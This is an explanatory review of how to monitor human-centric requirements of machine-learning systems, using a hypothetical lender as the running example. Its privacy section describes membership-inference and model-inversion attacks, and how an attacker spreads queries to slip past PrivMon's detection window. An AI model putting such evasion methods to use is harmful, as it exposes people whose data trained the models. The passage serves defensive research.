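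Finding out the right answer is the bigger obstacle, because the lender learns only later whether approved applicants repay and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could eventually detect over-reliance on bad advice to approve, but not over-reliance on bad advice to refuse, which is the kind that harms reliable applicants.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers check whether people and AI together get better results than people alone, instead of classifying each decision. This still requires knowing the right answers, and better results may only mean that people are following a mostly accurate AI more often.

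The lender could avoid the wait by mixing old applications with known outcomes into the officers' work. It could attach correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, then count how often officers accept each. This would take up staff time and cover only applicants the lender had approved, but it would measure reliance within weeks. A monitor could compute reliance from ordinary work where correct answers arrive quickly, as in a warehouse where staff check a predicted stock level by counting the boxes.

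None of this covers the applicants, who receive a decision rather than advice and so have nothing to accept or override. Somebody would have to ask them whether they trust the lender.

### The case for technical proxies

Technical signals have the advantage of being available immediately. Byun and Rayadurgam's monitor scored images in real time, while the aircraft could still act on the result, whereas a survey of pilots would come too late.

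Such signals might also help find misplaced reliance. A person over-relies on a model only when the model is wrong, so a signal that predicts errors identifies the cases where acceptance is risky. The lender could count how often officers accept the model's advice on applications unlike those in the training data. If the count rose, a manager could investigate years before the first defaults.

This works only if the signal predicts errors. Roy and colleagues have some evidence that theirs does, since their context-based network correctly identified 98% of objects in normal surroundings but only 30% of misplaced ones. But the tests of safety monitors showed that a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs misses errors on familiar ones. Officers may be least likely to question these errors, because nothing about the application looks unusual.

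Showing the signal to the people who use the advice is also risky. In the used-car experiment, participants took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, although agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be right. Loan officers could misread a high "trust score" in the same way. The lender should first use old loans to check whether the model makes fewer mistakes when the score is high, and then test whether officers who see the score reject more of the wrong advice.

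## Can privacy, explainability, well-being and other values be monitored?

Most of these values can be monitored, at least in part. Software can add up a system's energy use or check that its logs are complete without asking anyone. But the lender's records don't show whether refused applicants understood the reason or felt respected, so the lender would have to ask them. The available measures therefore range from numbers that update every minute to surveys that a company repeats a few times a year.

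### Privacy: who was in the training data?

Models tend to memorise some of their training records and respond to them differently from new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has somebody's details queries the model and uses this difference to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. The lender trained its model on past loans, so a successful attack would reveal that the person had once borrowed there. If a clinic had trained a model on patients with one disease, the attack could reveal a diagnosis.

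Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021), in *SHAPr*, present a score for how exposed each training record is. It is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's success among its members. SHAP scores use the same idea to divide a prediction among the inputs, whereas SHAPr divides the model's accuracy among the training records. With $n$ records, the score of record $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

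The sum runs over every possible set $S$ of the other records, and $U(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained only on $S$. A positive score means the record made the model more accurate, which Duddu and colleagues take as a sign that the model memorised it.

Nobody could train a model on every possible set of training records, so SHAPr approximates the score with a simple classifier that compares each test record with the most similar training records. For example, suppose the classifier uses only the nearest record and the test applicant repaid. The three training records, from nearest to farthest, are a borrower who repaid, one who defaulted and one who repaid. Their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1 because the classifier gets this applicant right. The third borrower has a positive score because the classifier would also be right if his record were the only one. SHAPr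 uses the five nearest records and adds up the scores over all test records.

Duddu and colleagues tested SHAPr on ten datasets by checking how many of the records that an attack identified also had positive scores. For a recent, strong attack, SHAPr flagged between 89% and almost 100% of the identified records. An older risk score, built around a different attack, flagged between 14% and 93%. The older score often did better than SHAPr on the attack it was built around.

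A score can reach such figures by flagging too many records. For the dataset of credit card applicants, the one most like the lender's, SHAPr flagged 99% of the records that the strong attack identified. But its F1 score, which also penalises wrong flags, was only 0.64. Together these figures imply that the attack identified only about half of the records SHAPr flagged. Duddu and colleagues regard excess flags as erring on the safe side, which is sensible for a review before release but would make SHAPr a poor alarm.

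SHAPr is also hardly a runtime metric, because it depends on the model, the training data and the test data, none of which change when a new application arrives. The lender would compute it once for each new version of the model. Computing it for 15,000 credit card records took about half an hour. The average scores could still help the lender check whether its model exposes women more than men, because on three datasets, groups that were easier to attack also had higher averages.

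Deleting the most exposed people's records would not necessarily protect everyone else. When the researchers removed up to half of the training records, starting with those that scored highest, the scores of the remaining records did not consistently fall. The researchers suggest that the retrained model memorised other records instead.

### Detecting an attack in progress

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PrivMon*, monitor the queries that a model receives. Some attackers submit many slightly altered copies of one photo. If the model's answer stays the same, the photo was probably in the training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker instead reconstructs a typical face from the training data by improving an image step by step. Both attacks produce many similar queries, which PrivMon detects as follows:

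1. A neural network converts each image into features that change little when somebody rotates or shifts it.
2. The software compresses the features into a code that it can compare quickly.
3. It finds the two most similar queries among the last 5,000.
4. If they are too similar to the new query, it rejects the new one.

| Attack | Success without PrivMon | Success with PrivMon | Ordinary queries rejected |
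|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes until the answer flips | 85–97% | 50–51% | 0–1.8% |
| Rotated or shifted copies | 79–94% | 50–74% | 1.6–4.5% |
| Reconstruction of faces | 65–89% | 10–12% | 0–0.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and 0% in the third, so PrivMon made most of these attacks nearly useless. It could process at least 540,000 small images a day on one server.

An attacker who knows about the 5,000-query window can try to spread the queries out. Ko and colleagues calculate how long this would take for an attack that needs 50,000 queries on a service that gets a million a day. Over 30 days, one query in 600 would belong to the attack, so at least one window would contain nine or more attack queries. Sending only one per window would take 250 days.

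That argument fails for attacks that need few queries per person. An attack with rotated copies used only 11 queries per photo. Ko and colleagues simulated an attacker who worked on many photos in parallel and sent only one copy of each per window. PrivMon then missed 90% to 98% of the attack's queries, and the attack succeeded almost as often as without a monitor. A window of 100,000 queries lowered the success rate to between 50% and 65%, but PrivMon then rejected 5% to 10% of ordinary queries.

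The tests covered only images, which would be a further problem for the lender. A customer can innocently send a series of similar queries too, for example by asking an online calculator about $10,000, then $9,000, then $8,000.

Neither method covers everyday privacy violations, such as the delivery drone filming people's homes. Naveed sketches a monitor that raises an alert if the drone stores or uploads any image except one of a safely delivered parcel. The system could then blur the image or shut down the component that recognises destinations. The metric would be the number of forbidden images, but to count them the monitor would have to determine what each image shows, and it could make mistakes.

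In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues say privacy monitors are scarce because developers take most privacy measures at design time. This explanation fits memorisation, which happens during training, but not the drone, which could store a forbidden image on any flight.

### Explainability: have the reasons changed?

For a simple linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.004 to the lender's estimate and the average income is $50,000, an income of $60,000 contributes 0.04.

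In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turn these scores into one metric that doesn't require ground truth labels. They compute the SHAP scores for a set of older cases and a set of new ones, then train a second model to predict from the scores which set each case came from. If its AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for safety monitors) is about 0.5, the second model does no better than chance, so the reasons behind the original model's predictions have not changed noticeably. A higher AUC means they have changed, and the second model's coefficients show which inputs are responsible.

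The metric can reveal changes that other drift monitors miss. Suppose the lender's new applicants earn less than the old ones but have been in their jobs longer, and the two effects cancel out. The model's scores look the same, but the reasons for them have changed. In another example, Mougan and colleagues made two previously independent inputs slightly correlated, without changing either input's own distribution. Tests on the SHAP scores clearly detected the change, while tests on the individual inputs missed it. But the researchers used 50,000 cases from each period, and the lender would need more than three years to collect that many.

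They also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. When they applied it to 2018 data, the explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the main cause of the change.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept drift, in which the model keeps giving the same scores for the same reasons. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Mougan's doctoral thesis, extends the approach to LIME, another method for estimating the influence of inputs. The 2025 review lists the thesis under drift and fairness, not interpretability, which fits what the metric measures.

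### Did anyone understand the explanation?

The AUC would stay at 0.5 even if the lender never explained a decision to anyone. Sending every applicant a SHAP plot might not help much. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, participants described such plots as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me". One participant thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. The lender could count how many refused applicants contest the decision and how many succeed, but these numbers would measure access to an appeal rather than understanding.

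*ContextualSHAP* (2025) notes that no standard metric exists for how well end users understand explanations. It asked users to rate how understandable explanations were, and they strongly preferred plots accompanied by text. Such ratings are easy to collect, but an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they are unreliable.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people charts of artificial data that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each chart that the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, the highlighted part was exactly right. For others, it overlapped with the right part by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new ones.

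Participants given explanations with 70% or 55% overlap predicted less accurately than those given fully correct ones. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Participants' own ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Applicants can't check whether an explanation is correct, so the lender shouldn't rely on a question such as "Did you understand our reasons?"

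The lender could use a similar prediction test, asking a sample of refused applicants whether the model would have approved them with $5,000 more income, or with two more years in their job. The software can compute the right answers, and the share of correct replies would be the metric. The test isn't perfect, since some of Baer's participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

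*Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses another objective test. Participants see three image classifiers that make identical decisions on five images but come with different explanations, and must pick the most accurate one. This test suits a laboratory better than a bank, because a refused applicant needs to understand one decision and has no reason to compare models.

### Sustainability

Energy per prediction is one of the easiest of these metrics to compute:

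$$\text{energy per prediction}=\frac{\text{average power}\times\text{time}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

If the lender's server draws 50 watts all day and scores 40 applications, each application uses 30 watt-hours. At 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is 9 grams per application.

Nearly all of this energy keeps an idle server running. With 4,000 applications a day and the same power use, the figure would fall to 0.3 watt-hours without any improvement to the model. A chatbot company could likewise report less energy per answer while its total consumption doubled, so a monitor should track the total as well. Neither number includes the energy for training the model or making the hardware.

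Teams already collect much of the necessary data. Nine sources in the 2025 review record processor use. Engineers could use this to roughly estimate power consumption, or buy a meter to measure it.

### Accessibility

A direct measure of accessibility is the share of people using assistive technology who complete a task. The lender could compare the completion rate of its online form among applicants who use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, with the rate among everyone else. If it added a voice assistant, it could make the same comparison for people with speech impairments.

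The obstacle is finding out who these people are. Browsers don't normally tell a website that a visitor uses a screen reader, and many people would rather not disclose a disability to a lender. Automatic checks can find some faults, such as a button without a text label, but a page that passes them all can still be confusing to listen to.

The lender could instead pay a panel of 20 screen reader users to complete a test application after every major change. If 12 of them succeeded, the completion rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 39% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show a serious problem if 90% of other applicants finish the form. The panel would miss smaller differences, and practice might make its members better at the form than first-time applicants.

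### Accountability

Someone can answer for a decision only if the organisation can reconstruct it. The lender could therefore measure the share of decisions with a complete record: the application, the model version, the score, the outcome and the name of any employee who changed it. The monitor could raise an alert at the first incomplete record.

A monitor that reads only the log can't detect decisions that were never logged, so it needs an independent count. If a lender sent 1,200 decision letters in a month but logged 1,188 decisions, 12 are unaccounted for. Its engineers could also rerun a random sample of old applications on the model version recorded for each. Any difference in the score would point to a faulty record.

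Complete logs are necessary for accountability but don't guarantee it. A lender's logs may show an employee's name on 300 approvals that she clicked through in an hour. The lender could also log every complaint and never correct a decision.

### Well-being and emotional reliance

A person who talks to a chatbot for five hours every night may be enjoying it, or may have stopped seeing friends. Repeated surveys can separate these cases better than session length can. A company could ask random users each month how they feel, how much time they spend with other people and how upset they would be to lose the chatbot. Suppose that 400 people answer each month, that well-being is on a scale from 0 to 100 and that its standard deviation is 20. The difference between two months then has a standard error of

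$$20\sqrt{\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{400}}\approx 1.4$$

so the company could reliably detect only changes of about three points or more. Serious harm to 2% of users would disappear in the average. If their scores fell by 30 points each, the average would fall by just 0.6.

A change in the average doesn't reveal its cause either. Well-being may fall in winter or during a recession, and some people may use a chatbot more because they were already lonely. The company could run an experiment, for example by suggesting breaks to a random half of its users for three months and comparing the two groups. This would measure the effect of the suggestions, but not of the chatbot as a whole.

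People's standards can also change. Users may not regard a poor recommendation as an error at first but may after a year, according to Google guidelines summarised in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023). The same satisfaction score could therefore reflect different experiences at different times.

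### Autonomy, honesty and respect

Some values become easier to measure once they are tied to a particular event. The drone company that imposes fixed delivery slots restricts its customers' self-direction, and it could measure the share of requests to change a slot that it grants. But customers who learn that requests are pointless stop making them, and if only a few easy requests remain, the share granted may rise. For honesty, the company could compare every final bill with the quoted price. A match would rule out one kind of dishonesty, but the quote itself could still be misleading.

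Respect usually requires human judgment. The lender could have two people read 100 refusal letters a month and mark the disrespectful ones. Suppose each marks ten letters, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 letters: the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. This sounds like strong agreement, but two people who each marked ten letters at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

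$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. When the value is 0.44, a change in the monthly count might reflect who read the letters more than how the lender wrote them. Clearer instructions could raise the value, but the readers might then agree on a definition of respect that applicants don't share. Some readers should therefore be people who have been refused a loan.

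### HM-Req: whose values count?

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) covers the step before any measurement, when people work out what they want from a system. It deals with machines that monitor people, such as a factory system that tracks workers near robots. Tracking can prevent accidents, but a manager could use the same data to punish slow workers.

HM-Req has two parts. The first is a restricted form of English with 87 permitted verbs and a fixed sentence structure. A requirement might be that, while a worker is in a dangerous area, the system shall track the worker's location by GPS. The requirement must also name the people it affects.

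In the second part, each of these people picks a value from a list of 56 by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and explains the choice. Schwartz's research places the values on a map, with compatible ones close together and opposed ones far apart. HM-Req measures the distance between two people's values and scales it to a conflict score from 0 to 1. In the example, the worker picks freedom and the manager picks authority, which gives a score of 0.55, among the highest quarter of possible scores. The manager and the product owner, who wants to protect workers' health, score only 0.27.

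The researchers tried the language on 84 requirements that they had not used to design it. They could express 66 fully and 15 partly, but could not express the other three. In a survey of 17 researchers and engineers, 16 thought the tool for finding conflicts could be useful. They had only viewed screenshots and an online version, though, and several had trouble writing correct requirements in the language.

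Pfister and colleagues call the score a naïve baseline and "not a measure of ethical correctness". They had no access to Schwartz's original data, so they used distances from his published map. Two people who both pick "freedom" would get a score of zero even if they wanted incompatible things.

HM-Req also measures nothing after the system goes into use. If the manager promised to use locations only after accidents, the tool would not detect a broken promise. But a requirement this precise would make it easier to build a monitor that could. Engineers could count the GPS records from outside the dangerous area, where the requirement gives no reason to track anyone. They could also log each time the manager opens a worker's location data and check whether an accident came before it. These checks would detect specific violations of workers' freedom, though they would not measure freedom itself.

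### What stands in the way?

The table sorts the requirements by their main obstacle, although several face more than one.

| Main obstacle | Requirements | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made tool | Energy use, complete logs, limits on stored data | Connecting existing records to a monitor |
| No observable signal | Accessibility, understanding of explanations, well-hidden privacy attacks | Tests with a sample of people, or simulated attacks |
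| Slow effects | Well-being, emotional reliance | Repeated surveys with a comparison group |
| No agreed definition | Autonomy, respect, honesty | Specific commitments, chosen with the people affected |

Naveed writes that human-centric requirements are hard to observe and to evaluate objectively. The partial measures suggest that even values such as respect can be measured to some degree, provided that nobody mistakes a measure for the value itself. Imperfect proxies are normal in monitoring. Some safety monitors, for example, treat an image's unfamiliarity as a sign of danger.

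The lack of an agreed definition need not prevent monitoring. Ahmad and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and surveyed 29 professionals, list ethical and explainability requirements as hard to specify, along with the definition of a pedestrian for a self-driving car. Engineers have still built monitors that stop cars for pedestrians, and monitors for fairness despite disagreement about what fairness means. In each case somebody chose a definition that software could check, and others can criticise that choice.

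A missing signal is harder to overcome, because without one the software has nothing to compute, however the value is defined. For understanding, respect and well-being, the signal has to come from people willing to answer questions, and the people a system has treated worst may be the least willing. If the lender's rudest letters drive some applicants away for good, its next survey will reach only the others, and its score for respect may go up.

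## Why do so few monitors handle several requirements?

Most human-centric monitors handle only one requirement, usually fairness or safety. A good explanation has to account for why they handle so few and why fairness and safety are more common than other requirements. The table separates what people have reported from what researchers have guessed.

| Explanation | Direct evidence | Conjecture |
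|---|---|---|
| Monitors take too much work | Practitioners name this as their main difficulty | That the work explains the lack of human-centric monitors |
| The requirements are hard to measure | Researchers report missing labels and other data problems | That teams skip the requirements that are hardest to measure |
| Nobody specifies what to monitor | Engineers report that they lack a basis for choosing metrics and limits | That better specifications would widen coverage |
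| Nobody is responsible | Many sources report unclear responsibilities | That human-centric requirements suffer most from this |
| Research communities work apart | Reviews find almost no overlap between some topics | That the separation causes narrow monitors |
| Scandals drew attention to fairness | None | The whole explanation |
| Buyers and the law do not ask | Fewer than half of one small group of practitioners brought up fairness | That more demand or a legal duty would widen coverage |

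The survey and interviews described below included no question about why teams leave a particular requirement unmonitored, so even the direct evidence is about the difficulties of monitoring in general.

### A survey of 91 practitioners

The most useful figures come from *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, for which Naveed's group surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. The group recruited 63 unpaid participants, mostly through direct messages on LinkedIn, and 30 more through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It excluded two of the Prolific participants for poor answers.

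The sample does not represent the whole industry. About 78% of respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and 67% worked in teams of ten people or fewer. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check where anyone worked. A large bank with its own risk department might have different problems.

About 77% of respondents said they monitored their systems. The researchers asked this group an open question about the challenges of monitoring, and sorted the answers into four themes:

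| Theme | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational overhead | 40% | Learning new tools, dealing with false alarms, paying for computing and labels |
| Set-up and configuration | 31% | Choosing metrics and thresholds |
| Integration | 21% | Connecting the monitor to existing software and data |
| Data quality and availability | 8% | Missing ground truth labels, privacy concerns about stored data |

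Only about 31 people, 34% of all participants, answered this question. If each named one difficulty, the 8% is two or three people.

Other questions covered the problems respondents had encountered, the aspects of a system they considered most important to monitor, and the improvements they wanted in monitoring tools. The percentages below are shares of all answers to each question. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

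| | Problems met | Monitoring priorities | Wanted improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model performance | 38% | 12% | 18% |
| Response time | 25% | 11% | – |
| Safety | – | 9% | – |
| Fairness | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Privacy | 11% (with security) | 8% | 9% |
| Accessibility | 1% | – | – |

Safety, fairness and privacy rank close behind performance as priorities. Transparency, accountability, explainability, trust and human values each received 3% to 5% of the answers. Human-centric aspects together received about half, partly because the list respondents chose from included many of them.

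Yet only a small portion of respondents reported monitoring aspects such as fairness and accessibility, and the paper does not give the number. It suggests the extra effort as "one possible reason", but this is a guess because nobody asked the respondents why.

Fairness made up only 8% of the reported problems, so teams may be right to spend their time elsewhere. But they may also be missing fairness problems. Users notice a slow response at once, whereas unfairness often becomes visible only when somebody compares groups, so teams without a fairness monitor would report few fairness problems even if they had many.

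### Is it too much work?

The survey's percentages alone are weak support for this explanation. The complaints came from people who had monitors, mostly for technical requirements, and had put up with the work. These complaints don't show that monitoring fairness takes more work than monitoring accuracy. For the lender, it may well take less, because free libraries already compute the approval gap, and the calculation needs no labels.

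The survey's list of tools is better evidence. Respondents used Prometheus and Grafana to monitor speed and computing resources, MLflow for model performance and drift, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for fairness, and firewalls and security scanners for security and privacy. A team that wants to cover one more requirement may therefore have to learn, connect and maintain another tool. This would explain why teams stop after a few requirements, whatever those requirements are.

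It could also explain why fairness can rank high and still go unmonitored. Suppose the lender's engineers have time to build two monitors. If they follow the survey's ranking, they build one for model performance and one for response time. Fairness ranks only slightly lower but gets no monitor.

The improvement respondents wanted most often was automated set-up and deployment, with 19%. One respondent complained that a monitoring tool had "very limited functionality" and took a long time to adapt to new requirements. Another wanted simple tools for small systems.

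In cars, computing power sets a harder limit. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on safety-critical systems. One interviewee said that a car has little computing power to spare, so a monitor must use very little memory and processing time. A monitor that uses too much can delay the system it is supposed to protect. Checking each extra requirement would use more of this limited capacity.

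Only eight of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues report the cost of monitoring as a challenge, fewer than the survey might suggest, while 14 offer ways to reduce it. But the review counts many kinds of work separately. Fifteen sources report trouble with thresholds and alerts, 16 report that monitoring depends on manual work, and seven report trouble connecting tools. These counts can't be added together because the same source can appear in several of them.

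### Are the requirements too hard to measure?

Researchers who describe their own monitors worry more about data than the survey's respondents did. In their 2025 review of 136 sources, Naveed and colleagues recorded the limitations that each source admits:

| Limitation | Sources |
|---|---|
| Data, such as a need for labels or large datasets | 33 |
| Operation, such as poor performance with large volumes of data | 18 |
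| Manual effort | 13 |

In the survey, by contrast, overhead came up five times as often as data problems.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted the cost of labelling data as overhead and the choice of metrics as part of set-up. Both are partly measurement problems, so the 8% for data underestimates how much measurement matters.

The rest may come from who was answering. A researcher usually tests a method on a fixed dataset and finds out where it fails, but never has to keep it running for years. An engineer who gave up on monitoring well-being because no data existed could not report problems with running such a monitor. Vendors have their own reasons not to mention limitations. None of the 36 gray sources in the 2025 review, which include many product pages, lists manual effort as a limitation, and nearly 70% list no limitations at all.

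Missing labels can't explain most of the gaps in coverage, though they are an obstacle and 15 sources in the 2026 review report them. In the 2025 review, 52% of the formal sources and 36% of the gray ones describe monitoring that needs no labels. Missing labels also don't affect whether a blind applicant can complete the lender's form.

Subjectivity better explains why few monitors cover requirements such as trust and respect. The 2025 review lists the difficulty of quantifying trust as a limitation inherent to the subject, citing one source. Only one other source in the review has a limitation of this kind. This evidence is thin, but researchers who found trust too hard to measure may never have published a monitor for it.

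A requirement can be easy to measure and still go unmonitored because nobody has asked for it. Sustainability is the clearest example, since energy use is easy to measure but hardly any source covers it. Conversely, people monitor fairness even though they disagree about what it means. Difficulty of measurement probably does matter in some cases, such as concept drift.

### Does anyone decide what to monitor?

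Heyn and colleagues give the most detailed account of this problem. They interviewed eight people from industry and two academics for 60 to 90 minutes each. The companies included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. From the answers, they identified 17 challenges in six groups, some about training data and some about monitors.

Five of the ten interviewees had trouble defining metrics for a monitor. One asked what score would ensure that the model had classified an object correctly. Another said that everyone considered the model's confidence important, but asked what could go wrong. Without knowing what could go wrong, an engineer can choose a confidence threshold but can't tell whether it makes the car safer.

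Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One had bought the model from a supplier who would not reveal the details. Engineers normally specify a safety check by working out how a fault in one part spreads to the next, which they can't do with a model whose parts are hidden.

Safety standards gave engineers little help in deciding how many failures to accept. An interviewee explained that ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it prescribes a development process and no failure rates. Machine learning models fail at some rate even when that process is flawless, so engineers had to set the limit themselves.

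These interviews took place before 2024 and involved only ten people, but newer sources report similar problems. Nine sources in the 2026 review report a lack of accepted standards for monitoring, and only two offer anything to address it. Nineteen report difficulty choosing between competing aims, such as catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms. The 2025 review adds that practitioners often choose what to monitor by intuition, by trial and error, or in response to past incidents.

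Choosing what to monitor based on past incidents favours technical requirements. If the lender's website stops working for an afternoon, somebody writes a report and an engineer adds a monitor for response time. A disrespectful refusal letter rarely leads to such a report.

Poor specification helps explain why monitors handle few requirements each, because people have to agree on a definition, a metric, a threshold and a response for every one. It cannot explain why safety gets more attention than privacy or accessibility. Heyn's interviewees worked on safety, one of the most frequently monitored human-centric requirements, and they struggled to specify it too.

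A related question is who should do this. In the 2026 review, 30 of the 94 sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills. The only challenge reported more often is finding the cause of a failure in a system with many parts. Ten sources offer help with responsibilities and skills, mostly through simpler dashboards and written procedures, but neither of these establishes who has to act when an alert arrives.

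At the lender, operations staff might be responsible for the website's speed and data scientists for the model's accuracy. Complaints about unclear refusals would go to customer service, whose staff have no say over the monitor. A monitor that checks whether applicants understand refusals could then go unbuilt, even if nobody opposes it, because proposing one isn't part of anyone's job.

The counts in the 2026 review may be biased. About two thirds of the challenges it recorded come from sources that present a method or a tool, and their authors have a reason to mention the problems it solves. The eight interview studies in the review mention an average of 5.5 challenges each, while the 39 tool websites average 1.6. Responsibilities might rank even higher if the review had included more interviews.

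### Do separate research communities produce separate monitors?

If research communities work separately, each may build monitors only for its own requirement. The 2025 review includes no source that covers both safety and fairness, but this alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because the two requirements often apply to different systems.

A better test is a system that needs both, such as a car's pedestrian detector. If it missed children or wheelchair users more often than other people, that would be both a safety problem and a fairness problem, and one monitor could count the missed detections for each group. The review includes no such monitor, which fits the idea that the communities rarely work together. But this is only one missing combination, and the safety researchers may have lacked data about the pedestrians.

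The divide between universities and companies has clearer consequences. All of the review's sources on privacy, trust and sustainability are academic. Across all topics, only 18 of the 136 sources report tests in an industrial setting, and those tests mostly covered model performance, drift and data quality. A company looking for a tested privacy monitor will therefore find mostly laboratory results. Naveed and colleagues recommend that researchers extend tools that companies already use, which would also make requirements easier to add.

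### Did scandals draw attention to fairness?

The 2025 review says that fairness has received the most attention in responsible machine learning, "possibly due to several high-profile incidents", but it does not test this explanation.

Papers on monitoring do cite well-known failures as reasons to monitor. The survey paper cites bias against women in Amazon's recruiting software, a fatal accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, and the failure of Zillow's house-pricing model. These concern fairness, safety and accuracy, all of which get a lot of attention from people who build monitors. But authors may also pick famous examples to justify work they were already doing.

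The timing only partly fits, because computer scientists had published a formal definition of fairness by 2012, four years before ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS made the subject famous. Most of the fairness monitors in the reviews came after the investigation, so the scandals may have helped turn existing mathematics into products.

Scandals don't explain interpretability as well, since it has almost as many sources as fairness but no comparable scandal. Both requirements have ready-made metrics, but those aren't a sufficient explanation either, because free software also exists for measuring privacy risks and few monitors use it. Comparing the dates of monitors for each requirement with the dates of major incidents and of the first free libraries could settle the matter.

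### What do buyers ask for?

For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) asked 13 practitioners which aspects of monitoring they needed. All 13 talked about model performance and data drift, but only five emphasised fairness, bias and tracking model versions. One of the five said that some of their models needed fairness monitoring. That is reasonable, since a model that predicts how many boxes a warehouse needs, for example, makes no decisions about people.

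In this paper, "human-centric" refers to the people who use a monitor rather than those the system affects. The interviewees wanted clear results they could act on, and monitors they could adapt to their own industry. Two of the three authors worked at Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software, and they recruited people who built such tools or needed them. The interviewees were therefore probably more interested in monitoring than most.

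The results look different from those of the 2025 survey, in which fairness came close behind performance. Part of the difference may come from how the questions were asked, since Shergadwala and colleagues let people name their needs, while the survey offered a list. People may sincerely choose fairness from a list but not think of it unprompted, and a buyer who does not think of it will not ask a vendor for it. Opinions may also have changed in the three years between the studies.

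Vendors sell fairness features, which suggests some demand, but customers may not use them. The 2026 review lists adoption as an open problem because practitioners face barriers even where tools are available.

Regulation could make up for weak demand, but respondents to the 2025 survey didn't treat it as urgent. "Regulatory compliance" made up 6% of the answers about priorities, half the share of model performance.

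### What Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk systems include models that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lender would have this duty if it operated in the EU and had built its own model. If it had bought the model, the seller would have the duty and might need data from the lender to fulfil it.

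The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 72*, sets out the duty as follows:

1. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.
2. It sets up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks.
3. Throughout the life of the AI system, it collects and analyses data on how the system performs.
4. It uses the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.

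Section 2 covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 72 therefore reaches human-centric requirements unevenly:

| Requirement | What Section 2 covers |
|---|---|
| Safety | Risks to people's health and safety |
| Fairness | Bias in the data, and risks to fundamental rights |
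| Privacy | Risks to fundamental rights, alongside separate data protection law |
| Accountability | Logs and technical documentation |
| Transparency | Information for the organisation that uses the system |
| Accessibility | Nothing specific, since the duty is in Section 3 |
| Well-being, trust, sustainability | Nothing specific |

Even this partial list is broader than what most existing monitors cover. A lender that followed it would look at fairness, privacy and records together, but might still not learn whether refused applicants understood its letters.

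A provider could also comply with Article 72 without a runtime monitor. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers all activities by which providers collect and review experience with their systems to find out whether they need to correct or prevent something. These activities could include regular audits, complaints and interviews with users. Article 72 does not specify metrics, thresholds or how often a provider must check them. Banks and other financial institutions may also build the monitoring into procedures that financial law already requires of them.

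### The postponement

The duty has had little chance to change anything so far, because in July 2026 the EU adopted a law that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the obligations in Chapter III now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

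Article 72 is in Chapter IX, not Chapter III. But a provider can hardly evaluate whether its system still meets requirements that do not yet apply, so in practice the monitoring duty depends on the same dates as those requirements.

Guidance on what to monitor is late too. The original law, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission then proposed to drop the common plan and give companies more flexibility. Under the final text, the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for credit models begin. The template could help with the specification problem that Heyn's interviewees described, unless it is so vague that each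 provider still has to choose its own metrics.

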